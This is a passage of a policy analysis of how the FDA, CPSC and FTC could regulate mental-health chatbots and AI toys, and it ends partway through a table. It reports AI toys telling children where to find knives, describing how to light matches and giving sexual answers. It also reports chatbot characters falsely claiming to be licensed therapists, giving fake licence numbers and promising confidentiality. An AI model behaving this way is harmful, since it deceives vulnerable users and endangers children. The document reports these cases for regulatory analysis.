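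A sham is harder to design for a chatbot than for a game that trains attention, where another game that trains nothing in particular will do. If the sham chatbot talks only about films and the weather, a depressed participant will soon guess that it isn't treating them. If it runs on the same model without the instructions to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, it will still respond sympathetically to what the participant says, and may well suggest going for a walk. That trial would measure what the therapy instructions add to an ordinary chatbot, and the difference could be very small even if both versions helped.

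A company could instead compare its chatbot with a human therapist in a non-inferiority trial, which is designed to show that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than an existing one. The FDA listed this design among those it wanted its panel to discuss. It doesn't require a sham chatbot, but patients would know which treatment they had, and the trial would probably have to be large. Matching a therapist would show that patients could reasonably use the chatbot in a therapist's place, whereas beating a sham shows that the company's method works.

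### What the Therabot trial found

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot used a waiting list instead of either control. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) recruited 210 American adults whose screening had shown significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, put the other 104 on the waiting list, and measured symptoms at four and eight weeks.

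After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. By eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more in the Therabot group. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

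These are large differences for a mental health treatment, and the study is good evidence that people with real symptoms will use a generative chatbot and feel better. But it is much weaker evidence than a maker would want to submit to the FDA. People on a waiting list know that they are getting nothing, so the comparison can't separate the effects of Therabot's therapy from those of hope and attention. Participants rated their own symptoms, and eight weeks is a short time in the course of depression. The research team also monitored conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed at risk or Therabot answered badly, so the trial's safety results may not apply to a chatbot that people use without supervision.

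### The panel's advice in November 2025

According to the FDA, its outside advisers had similar doubts and thought waiting lists may not be ideal controls for such studies. They wanted participants who resemble real patients, outcome measures that fit the condition, and analyses that count adverse events and missed cases. For versions sold without a prescription, they asked for high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period, and thought it might be important to show that an autonomous chatbot does as well as one with human involvement.

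The panel was more comfortable with chatbots for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots* says members were hesitant to recommend unsupervised use for higher-risk patients, including minors and people at risk of suicide. For children and adolescents, they wanted large trials run by specialists and devices developed separately for each age group. A company that followed all this advice might need several trials before it could offer one product to both adults and children.

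Panel members said that the relation between how much patients use a device, how ill they are and how well they do is poorly understood and needs study. This bears directly on emotional dependence. Software companies usually treat heavy use as success, but heavy use of a therapy chatbot could mean that a patient is sticking to the treatment, or that the patient is getting worse and has nobody else to talk to. The panel also proposed overuse warnings, limits on screen time, and a one-tap button for emergency help.

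The panel wanted companies to keep collecting the same kinds of data after launch as before, and to watch for a product drifting away from its intended use. It also wanted the doctor who prescribes the chatbot to be able to see how the patient uses it. The panel's advice doesn't bind the FDA, but a company planning a trial would be unwise to ignore it.

### Reporting injuries and changing the model

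Under 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer must also tell the FDA, normally within 30 days, when it receives information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer doesn't have to be sure of the cause, which is helpful for chatbots because causation is so hard to prove.

Device makers must report serious injuries, defined as injuries or illnesses that are life-threatening, permanently impair the body, or need medical intervention to prevent permanent impairment. A suicide attempt would usually qualify, and a psychotic episode might, depending on how the company interprets "permanent impairment". Months of dependence, lost sleep and quarrels with family almost certainly would not. Makers must also report any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so they could have to report a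 chatbot's failure to recognise a suicidal message even if the user came to no harm.

The FDA handles models that change after review through a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and the agency agrees to them in advance. For generative devices, the FDA says it would look at how specific the planned changes are, what limits apply to automatic updates, and how the maker will track performance and inform users. This suits a company that controls its own model, but if a company rents one, the supplier may change it in ways the plan doesn't cover.

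### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper tries to fit all this into one scheme, based on its grid that ranks risk by autonomy and consequences. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, gives some of the agency's examples. Advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department ranks high, even though it is only information, while advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low.

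Adding "talk to your doctor" to a therapy chatbot's directive answer does not make it less directive. Patients may be unable to spot a mistake, so a device for them may rank higher than the same device for clinicians. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, because one that starts with sleep tips can end with advice about stopping an antidepressant. A chatbot that sent every user to hospital, or none, would also count as a failure.

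The paper proposes assessing devices roughly as medicine assesses doctors, whom examiners can't test on every patient they will meet. In the first stage, called benchmarking, the maker runs large numbers of simulated tests on the finished product, covering up to ten kinds of ability. These include recognising an emergency without giving false reassurance, staying within scope when a user manipulates the device emotionally, admitting uncertainty, and behaving consistently in long conversations. None of the ten in Innolitics' table is specifically about emotional dependence or a delusion that grows over weeks, though the long-conversation tests might catch some of these delusions.

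In the second stage, clinical confirmation, the maker checks that these results hold with real people. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists methods ranging from testing the device on old patient data to a prospective clinical study. One is "shadow" use, in which the device produces answers that are not used in anyone's care. The FDA does not suggest that every device needs a prospective trial, but it has not said which devices do. Covington points out that the grid doesn't yet correspond to Classes I, II and III or to fixed levels of evidence.

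For mental health, the competency scheme tests safety better than effectiveness. A chatbot might answer questions about the treatment guidelines correctly, respond kindly and spot every suicidal message in a benchmark without making its users any less depressed. Only a comparison group can show whether users improved more than they would have without it. Covington reads the paper as keeping the existing standard of evidence, so a controlled trial would remain the natural way to show that a treatment for depression works.

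The paper also covers companies that build devices on another developer's model. That developer could voluntarily file confidential information about the model with the FDA in a foundation model device master file, including its training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to give notice of updates. A device maker could then refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to provide evidence for its own product. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a company that already sells a general-purpose chatbot without FDA involvement has no obvious incentive to do so.

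### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if its maker monitors it more closely once it is on the market. Makers could periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which lobbied for this approach and has a commercial interest in it, argues that a premarket trial tests only one version of a model in one population, while monitoring continues as the product changes and catches failures nobody predicted.

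A trial of 210 people will probably miss a harm that affects one user in ten thousand, but a company that monitors millions of transcripts could find it. Monitoring is much weaker evidence of benefit. People on Therabot's waiting list improved by about four points in eight weeks without the chatbot, so a company that tracked only its own users would see a similar improvement even if its product did nothing. Users who get worse may also stop logging in, and the company would not know why.

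Lenz also thinks that the premarket suggestions fit within existing processes but that the postmarket controls may require new legal authority. If the FDA relaxed its premarket requirements before Congress strengthened its postmarket authority, it would give up proof in exchange for monitoring that it might not be able to enforce.

### What the commenters wanted

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed using the grid as "a de facto new classification system". It warned that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around categories, and asked for clear criteria with worked examples. It also objected to the idea of "competency", preferring tests of the specific tasks a device performs, and urged the FDA not to presume that a device is riskier because patients use it. That last request is weak for psychiatry, because the Chamber itself reasons that risk is lower when a qualified reviewer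 checks the output before a decision is made, and a person alone with a therapy chatbot has no such reviewer.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers mainly want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. In an earlier consultation on AI devices, patients called for stronger postmarket reporting, while device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing frameworks and add no new requirements, according to MedTech Dive.

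### What the FDA has authorised so far

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker kept by a company with its own app, counted 1,614 authorisations in the list's 4 September 2026 version and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. The apps the FDA has authorised are narrower. In July 2026, for example, it cleared Motivista, which is not a conversational AI, to treat negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, alongside care from a clinician.

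Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, found six aids for diagnosing autism on the FDA's list of authorised AI devices. The FDA's own briefing paper counts autism among mental illnesses, so the agency's broader statement in November 2025, that none of its authorised AI devices was for mental health, needs qualifying. These aids help clinicians reach a diagnosis and do not treat anyone by conversation, so they offer little precedent for a therapy chatbot.

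The FDA may issue more specific advice. Moen notes that the agency's agenda for the 2026 fiscal year included guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, but listed it among documents still "under construction", with no publication date.

Limbic's generative AI therapy product, Unpacked, does not have FDA authorisation. Limbic sells it under TEMPO, the FDA's pilot for gathering real-world data. The pilot covers depression and anxiety, and requires patients to use the device alongside outpatient treatment supervised by a clinician. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* infers that the FDA must have found the clinical evidence sufficient to let Unpacked on to the market. This inference goes too far if it means that Unpacked has met the usual standard, since Limbic is expected to use the data it collects to support a later 510(k) or De Novo submission.

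## Whether the CPSC can treat a chatbot as a consumer product

A chatbot that is not a medical device might still come under the CPSC, which regulates household products such as toasters, cots and toys. The CPSC would need to show that the chatbot is a "consumer product" and poses a "risk of injury", but not that its maker intended it to treat a disease. Congress defined both terms in the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972), when household products were physical objects. The CPSC's current leadership has ruled out covering psychological harm, but the Act's wording allows a broader reading.

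### Whether software is an "article"

The Act defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a company produces or distributes for sale to consumers or for their "personal use, consumption or enjoyment". The definition does not mention software or explain what an article is.

A chatbot can qualify even if it is free. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, a 2018 legal analysis, explains that the Act's definition of a consumer product covers things people get without buying them, such as leased goods and promotional gifts. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, interprets "article" as a "distinct article of commerce" and looks for significant marketing to consumers. ChatGPT has its own name, advertising and subscriptions, so it could meet that test. Courts have also said they should read the definition generously because the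 Act is a safety law. Congress excluded certain products, such as tobacco and aircraft, but did not list software.

On the other side, much of the Act makes sense only for physical goods. CPSC inspectors may enter factories and warehouses, customs officials must supply samples of imports, and a court can order a dangerous product seized. These powers are a poor fit for a program that runs on a company's servers and sends text to a phone. Its user arguably receives a service rather than a product. Every product the Act excludes is also physical, which suggests that Congress had only physical things in mind.

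Software built into a physical product is a much easier case because it is a component of an article. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), CPSC staff wrote that no statute authorises the agency to regulate AI applications specifically, but that it has authority over consumer products with AI built in. According to a notice in the report, the Commission has neither reviewed nor accepted it, so it does not bind the agency.

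The CPSC has also handled recalls caused by software faults. In 2014, Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence an alarm by waving could stop it from sounding in a fire. Nest disabled the feature with an update over the internet. Although the fault was in the software, the recalled product was a physical device and the danger was fire.

The component argument might extend to a chatbot that a phone maker builds into its handsets. It is weaker for an app downloaded from another company, and weaker still for a chatbot in a web browser. A court could go either way on a standalone chatbot, but the CPSC is probably more likely to lose because the Act focuses on physical goods.

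### Whether mental illness is a "risk of injury"

Congress defined a risk of injury as "a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness". It did not limit the definition to bodily harm, although it used the phrase "grievous bodily injury" in a separate section on reporting lawsuits. A psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital is a serious illness in the ordinary sense. Depression might count as a frequent illness if a product caused it in many people. Dependence on a chatbot, or a few weeks of bad sleep, would be much harder to fit within this definition.

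The CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, rejects this reading. In *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair* (2026), he told toy makers that injury has "always meant physical injury" at the agency. He said the CPSC is not "equipped or authorized" to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm, and that doing so would be a novel expansion of its mandate. The agency's long practice is some evidence of what the Act means, but a speech is not a binding rule, and a court would interpret the Act for itself.

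A future Commission could also take a different view. Boyle (2025), then a commissioner, said in *Statement of Commissioner Mary T. Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act* that she was "particularly concerned" about AI products that simulate human companionship and might manipulate children and teenagers. She wanted the CPSC to play an active role in identifying the risks of AI products, but did not argue that the Act covers psychological injury.

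With suicide and self-harm, the dispute is instead about causation, because the statutory definition includes death and an overdose is a physical injury on anyone's reading. Feldman would also exclude physical harm unless its proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to carry legal responsibility, was "a product's physical characteristics or operation". If "physical" applies to both nouns, his test excludes a suicide that a chatbot encouraged. If it applies only to "characteristics", the test might cover that suicide, because conversation is how a chatbot operates. Feldman probably means the first, narrower reading, since he also said that the CPSC "is not a content regulator". Congress did not write either limit into the definition, although any order about what a chatbot may say would also face free speech objections.

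### Why a medical device is outside the CPSC's reach

Congress excluded medical devices from the definition of a consumer product, using the same definition of a device that the FDA applies. If the FDA established that a companion chatbot was a device, the CPSC could not regulate it as a consumer product under the Act. According to a CPSC guide to other agencies' responsibilities, the FDA is responsible for medical devices, but the CPSC may share jurisdiction over some products for children.

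The exclusion applies to any product that is a device, even if the FDA does not actively regulate it. The "skill of the day" tool for psychiatric patients is a device, so it is outside the CPSC's jurisdiction even though the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements. This exclusion does not cover healthy-lifestyle software, which Congress removed from the device definition in 2016. If software can be an article, the CPSC therefore has a stronger case for jurisdiction over a sleep coach than over a coping tool for people with a diagnosed anxiety disorder.

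### What a chatbot maker would have to report

If a chatbot were a consumer product and mental illness an injury, its maker would have a duty to report problems. Under section 15(b), manufacturers, distributors and retailers must "immediately inform" the CPSC when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion, even without proof, that a product has a defect which could create a substantial product hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A chatbot company might find such information in its conversation logs. Companies must also report a product that violates a rule, standard or ban the CPSC enforces, or a voluntary standard it has relied on, though this would matter for chatbots only if such a rule or standard covered them. An app store might have the same duties if it counts as a retailer.

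Section 37 also requires a manufacturer to report lawsuits over death or grievous bodily injury once three involving the same product model have ended in a settlement or a judgment for the claimant within a set two-year period. The families' lawsuits against chatbot makers could reach that number. But Congress defined a "model" by its functional design, warnings and other features that could affect safety. A company that updates its language model every few months could argue that each version is a separate product model and that none has reached three.

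### What recalling a model could mean

The CPSC can order a recall if it finds a "substantial product hazard". Where no safety rule applies, this means a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. The CPSC considers the pattern of the defect, the number of defective products and the severity of the risk. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, which would count heavily because even a rare failure could injure many people.

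Showing a defect would be harder. If a chatbot gave a teenager instructions for self-harm because its safety filter failed, most people would call that a malfunction. But a chatbot that agrees too readily may be working as its maker intended, so the CPSC would have to show that the design itself is defective. Congress expressly exempted the CPSC from having to compare the costs and benefits of a recall.

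Congress wrote the recall remedies for physical goods, but most of them have a plausible equivalent for software:

| Remedy in the Act | Possible equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Stop distribution | Switch the model off, or close it to new users |
| Give notice | Put a warning in the app and email account holders |
| Repair | Retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions or remove a feature |
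| Replace | Move users to an earlier or different model |
| Refund | Return subscription fees, which would give free users nothing |

When the CPSC judges whether a company's recall plan is effective, it must consider whether the repair "changes the intended functionality of the product". Making a companion chatbot less affectionate might remove the hazard but also the reason people use it. A recall would also work badly for models people have downloaded to their own computers, because the developer cannot change those copies.

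The CPSC can generally order a recall only after a hearing, and the company can then challenge the order in court. The agency therefore usually negotiates a voluntary recall, according to the Congressional Research Service. It can go straight to court over a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury", but it rarely does.

Investigators would also have trouble establishing what went wrong. Speakers at a 2021 CPSC forum warned that products which change over time are hard to evaluate after an incident. The version of the chatbot a victim used might no longer exist.

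### Why a mandatory standard is unlikely

The CPSC can also write safety standards. A standard might require chatbots to detect a minimum share of suicidal messages, or to carry a warning about long conversations. But Congress requires the CPSC to rely on a voluntary industry standard instead if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and the industry is likely to follow it.

If no voluntary standard is good enough, the CPSC can issue its own only after making findings on how serious the risk is, how much the public needs the product, and how the rule would affect the product's usefulness and price. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that the rule is the least burdensome one that adequately reduces the risk. If anyone challenges the rule, a court will uphold it only if substantial evidence supports these findings. To ban a product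 outright, the CPSC must also find that no feasible standard would protect the public.

By 2018, the CPSC had issued only about 40 mandatory rules and bans under the Act, most of them before Congress tightened the procedure in 1981. A chatbot rule would be especially difficult because the CPSC would need to estimate how much illness chatbots cause and how much of it the rule would prevent, then weigh that against the comfort other users might lose. A standard also applies only to products manufactured after it takes effect, and it is unclear when a continually updated chatbot is "manufactured".

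### Why injury records rarely name a chatbot

Much of the CPSC's injury data comes from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), which collects reports of product-related injuries from dozens of hospital emergency departments. The agency uses this sample to estimate national totals. This works well when a child has swallowed a button battery, because the product is visible on an X-ray. When someone arrives after an overdose, the doctor records the drug and perhaps a psychiatric diagnosis. A chatbot will appear in the notes only if the patient or a relative mentions it and staff write it down. RAND found that most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody, which suggests that such records will be rare.

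The CPSC also collects information from the states on accidental deaths connected with consumer products, and buys certificates for deaths likely to involve one. Suicides are not accidents, and the agency has little reason to look for a product that a certificate doesn't mention. Feldman says the CPSC is rebuilding NEISS to use AI to handle far more electronic health records. This could find more mentions of chatbots, but it will not find conversations that nobody told the hospital about.

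SaferProducts.gov, the CPSC's public reporting site, is better suited to this kind of harm. A report must identify the product and its maker and describe the harm. Congress defined harm for this purpose as "injury, illness, or death", or a risk of one of these. A parent who has read a child's chat history could supply this information. The CPSC would still have to accept that a chatbot is a product it regulates.

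### AI toys

A toy with a chatbot inside is the clearest case for the CPSC, because the toy is an article and the software is part of it. If the toy is mainly for children 12 or younger, it is also a "children's product", which must undergo independent testing against any children's safety rules that apply to it. Printing a higher age on the box does not by itself exempt the toy, because under the Act the maker's label counts only if it is reasonable, and the way the toy is advertised counts too. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that many Amazon listings promoted AI toys for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18.

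The best-known tests of AI toys are by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that first covered these toys in *TOYLAND REPORT 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). According to ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*, some toys discussed sexually explicit topics and expressed sadness when a child tried to stop playing.

In 2026, PIRG tested seven toys. A $120 stuffed panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. A plastic bunny sold for children as young as three gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although its maker had promised a review after the first tests. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on. A third toy, the Kumma teddy bear, had failed badly in 2025, and its maker had temporarily suspended sales, but in 2026 it cut off inappropriate conversations,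 even long ones. It took a second round of tests to find out that a software repair had apparently worked for Kumma but not for the bunny. PIRG's results show what these toys can say to an adult tester, but not how often children hear it or come to harm.

Under Feldman's test, the toys' sexual talk and feigned sadness are non-physical hazards, so he would not regulate them. But a child who follows a toy panda's instructions for lighting a match could be burned, which is a physical injury. The CPSC would then have to decide whether the toy's "operation" caused the burn or whether the instructions were only content.

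In January 2026, Senators Klobuchar, Cantwell and Markey urged the CPSC to protect children from AI products. Their letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, cited parents whose children had died after talking to chatbots. Feldman replied on 13 February that the agency's mission has traditionally been limited to physical injury, according to *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act*, a briefing on state legislation by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

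Three days later, at the Toy Fair, Feldman said the CPSC's data contained no evidence that AI in toys had injured children. Given how the agency collects its data, that is weak evidence that the toys are safe, particularly for harms it does not count as injuries. He reminded manufacturers of their duty to report harm under section 15(b). He also pointed to the industry's toy standard, ASTM F963, whose requirements become mandatory when the standard is updated. The committee that writes it could add tests for chatbots, which might spare the CPSC much of the usual rulemaking. But Feldman asked the industry for standards consistent with his reading of the Act, which would seem to rule out tests for emotional manipulation.

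Retailers have done more than the CPSC so far. In *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, Belsky (2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had removed the toys PIRG flagged. On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. Neither company agreed in its initial response.

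### The Commission in late 2026

The CPSC has five commissioner seats, three of them filled. President Trump fired three Democratic commissioners, including Boyle, in May 2025. A federal judge reinstated them, but an appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026). The judge closed the case on 30 November, the outlet reported in *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). The text of the Act still allows a president to remove commissioners only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but after these rulings, a president who disagreed with Feldman's view of psychological harm could probably replace the CPSC's leadership quickly.

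CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced that Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze had joined Feldman by 8 September, which restored the quorum the Commission needs to do business.

The agency is small and may get smaller. It had about 545 staff and a budget of about $151 million in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *CPSC notification requirements, recalls and recent enforcement actions*. The budget request for 2027 is for 459 employees and $135 million, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), which opposes the cuts. The administration also wants to move the CPSC's functions into the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. That would require an act of Congress, as the Consumer Federation of America (2025) noted when the administration made the same proposal a year earlier.

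Accounts conflict on how well the agency is working. Former staff fear that it is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*. In October 2026, the CPSC publicised a report in which its inspector general recognised progress on longstanding management problems. Feldman points to a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, but the enforcement he describes mostly targets dangerous imports. He says the agency is hiring specialists in AI and data science, but he describes their work as part of modernising its own operations, not as preparation for investigating chatbots.

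## How the FTC could act through its deception and unfairness powers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Because the FTC's authority depends on a company's conduct rather than the type of product it sells, it covers every commercial chatbot, and the agency does not have to decide whether a chatbot is a medical device or a consumer product. It is harder for the FTC to show that a company misled people or caused a kind of injury that the law recognizes.

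### Which companies the Act covers

*Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, describes the agency's mandate as covering "most sectors of the economy". The main exceptions are industries with their own regulators, such as banks and airlines. Genuine charities are also outside the FTC Act, which covers corporations that operate for their own or their members' profit. A suicide-prevention charity that ran a free chatbot might be exempt for that reason, but a company that gives its chatbot away to attract subscribers or advertisers would not.

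The FTC can act against a company even if the FDA has decided not to regulate its product. A wellness app for sleep may avoid all of the FDA's device requirements and still break the law if its advertising is false. A company that sells a therapy chatbot may have to answer to both agencies.

### What counts as deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company deceives consumers if it says or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the statement or omission is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in a comment to the agency that the FTC need not show that any particular consumer was deceived. The FTC also does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that a doctor could trace an illness to the chatbot.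 This makes deception the easiest basis for a case about psychological harm.

Only some of the facts a company leaves out are material. *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (Mufarrige, 2026), by the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gives the example of a car buyer, who needs to know the full price but not how the engine works. Similarly, someone choosing a chatbot for emotional support does not need to know how many parameters the model has, but they might well choose differently if they knew that no clinician had worked on it or that the company's staff could read their conversations.

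The FTC treats implied claims much like express ones and judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves. If an app's advertisement shows a woman crying in bed, then typing on her phone, then laughing with colleagues, it implies that the app relieves depression, even though nobody mentions an illness. When a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as children or sick people, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A line in the terms of service will not usually correct a false impression from the headline.

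*AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, a November 2026 report from Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives two examples of claims that might mislead in this way. Some developers promote their chatbots as based on therapeutic approaches, which experts told GAO can lead users to expect care comparable to a professional's. Two companies have advertised that the FDA gave their chatbots a designation for accelerated review. The claim may be literally true, but the designation does not guarantee authorisation, and a depressed person could easily conclude that the FDA had approved the product.

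Complete silence is harder to attack as deception. In 1984, the FTC concluded that the tractor maker International Harvester had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by not properly warning farmers about fuel spurting from hot tanks. By the same logic, a chatbot company that never mentions safety is a poor target for a deception case, and the FTC would have a much stronger case against one that calls its product safe for teenagers while its own tests show the filters failing in long conversations.

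### Evidence for health claims

A company must have a reasonable basis for any factual claim about its product before making it. For health claims, the FTC normally requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which it defines as tests or studies that qualified experts have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. In 2022 guidance that covers health apps as well as pills and foods, the agency said this will generally mean randomised controlled trials in people. A federal appeals court broadly supported that approach in a 2015 case about pomegranate juice. It agreed that the seller needed at least one such trial before claiming to treat or prevent disease, but rejected a blanket requirement for two.

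The FTC has already applied these principles to products sold for their mental benefits. In 2016 the maker of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, agreed to pay $2 million to settle charges that it lacked adequate proof for its claims, including that the games could delay memory loss in old age. The maker of a wellness app advertised as "proven to reduce anxiety" could face the same charge if it lacked adequate proof, even if the FDA had never reviewed the app.

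The evidence also has to match the claim. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC complaint that Mufarrige described, the tool worked for academic writing, but in the company's own tests it was 53.2% accurate on anything else. A company could make the same mistake by testing a therapy chatbot on adults with mild depression and then advertising it to teenagers. The Therabot trial could support a carefully worded claim that adults who used Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list. It would not support a claim that Therabot is as good as a therapist, or any claim about a rival's chatbot built on a different model.

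This requirement affects therapy chatbots and wellness apps most. A trial could hardly test a claim such as "someone to talk to after a hard day." Makers of general-purpose chatbots seldom need to promise health effects, because people confide in the products anyway.

For those companies, promises about safety matter more. Mufarrige cited a 2025 case in which the FTC alleged that Pornhub's operators had deceived users about their efforts to remove child sexual abuse material. A chatbot company makes a similar promise when it announces that its model recognises distress and responds appropriately. If the company knew that the model often failed to do so, the FTC could bring a deception case even if the company had made no health claims. The drawback is that this gives companies a reason to promise nothing about crisis safeguards.

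### A chatbot that claims to be a licensed therapist

In June 2025, almost two dozen consumer and digital rights groups asked the FTC to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio (404 Media, *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*). Both services let users create characters for other people to talk to. The complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (Consumer Federation of America, 2025), also went to attorneys general and licensing boards across the country. The Consumer Federation of America's summary (2025) lists characters that posed as licensed therapists, gave made-up licence numbers and falsely claimed that conversations were confidential.

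TechSpot reported that users had exchanged 46 million messages with one Character.AI persona that called itself a licensed CBT therapist, and that a therapy character on Meta's platform had 2 million interactions. A few thousand heavy users could account for much of the message total, but with counts this high, either company would still struggle to argue that it had not noticed these characters.

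When a chatbot character says "I'm a licensed therapist", it makes an express claim that is false, because states license only people. The claim also concerns health, and the FTC presumes that health claims are material. The companies' best defence is that no reasonable user would believe the claim, because the service tells users that its characters are not real people. But a user can know that they are talking to software and still believe that licensed clinicians designed or supervise it, and a licence number encourages that belief. A general notice is also less effective when the character repeats the false claim whenever the user asks.

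The companies could also argue that they did not make the claim. As with the FDA's test of intended use, this argument is strongest when a user wrote the character. The FTC would then probably have to argue that the company gave someone else the means to deceive, and the agency has recently become more cautious about that theory.

The FTC is cautious because of its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. The FTC imposed a consent order on Rytr in 2024 and set it aside in December 2025. Mufarrige explained that the FTC's complaint had not alleged that Rytr supplied deceptive material or an inherently deceptive product, or that it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the tool unlawfully. The case against a therapist persona is stronger on both counts. A character that gives out a fake licence number is deceptive in itself, unlike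 a blank writing tool. Both companies also had reason to know about such characters once the June 2025 complaint had described them.

The false promise of confidentiality may be the simplest claim for the FTC to bring. If a company stores the conversations, lets staff review them or trains models on them, the FTC can prove the promise false from the company's own records, without needing a psychiatrist to testify.

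The FTC has also acted against an AI product that its maker compared to a professional. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, voted as a commissioner for a case against DoNotPay, which had promoted its "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one. Because DoNotPay made that claim in its own marketing, the case is a close precedent for an app that its maker advertises as an AI therapist, but a less close one for a character invented by a user.

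An earlier complaint did concern a company's own marketing. In January 2025, Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) announced a filing against Luka, the maker of Replika. *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing* (Chow, 2025) described Replika as a chatbot that offers romantic companionship. The groups allege that Luka aims its advertising at vulnerable people and designs the product to manipulate them. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the groups, said Luka promises users a girlfriend and therapist that will cure their loneliness and "treat their mental illness". If the advertisements make that claim, expressly or by implication, Luka needs scientific evidence for it. The claim would also help the FDA argue that Replika is a medical device.

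The FTC has no duty to act on complaints like these. As of early December 2026, no FTC case based on either one is publicly known.

### The three-part test for unfairness

The FTC's unfairness power can cover harm that involves no false statement, such as when a companion chatbot draws a teenager into self-harm even though its maker described it accurately. Congress limited this power in 1994. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The word "likely" allows the agency to act before an injury occurs if it has good evidence that one is coming.

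Congress took the three conditions from a 1980 FTC policy statement. In it, the agency said that substantial injury usually means financial loss, but that "unwarranted health and safety risks" may also qualify. It added that "emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" will not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC wrote that emotional harm will not "ordinarily" make a practice unfair. This is the main obstacle to an unfairness case over psychological harm, though a smaller one than it first appears. The FTC's example was an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes or beliefs, which is very different from a psychotic episode. "Ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, and the agency added in a footnote that emotional effects might count in an extreme case with clearly demonstrated tangible injury. Congress left the sentence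 out when it added the unfairness test to the statute in 1994. But the Senate committee that reported the bill wrote that emotional harm alone should not be enough, and a court would probably take that into account. In 2016, a federal appeals court doubted that intangible harm to patients from a leak of their medical data was substantial injury.

The injuries that people attribute to chatbots would fare differently under this test:

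| Alleged harm | Is it likely to count as substantial injury? |
|---|---|
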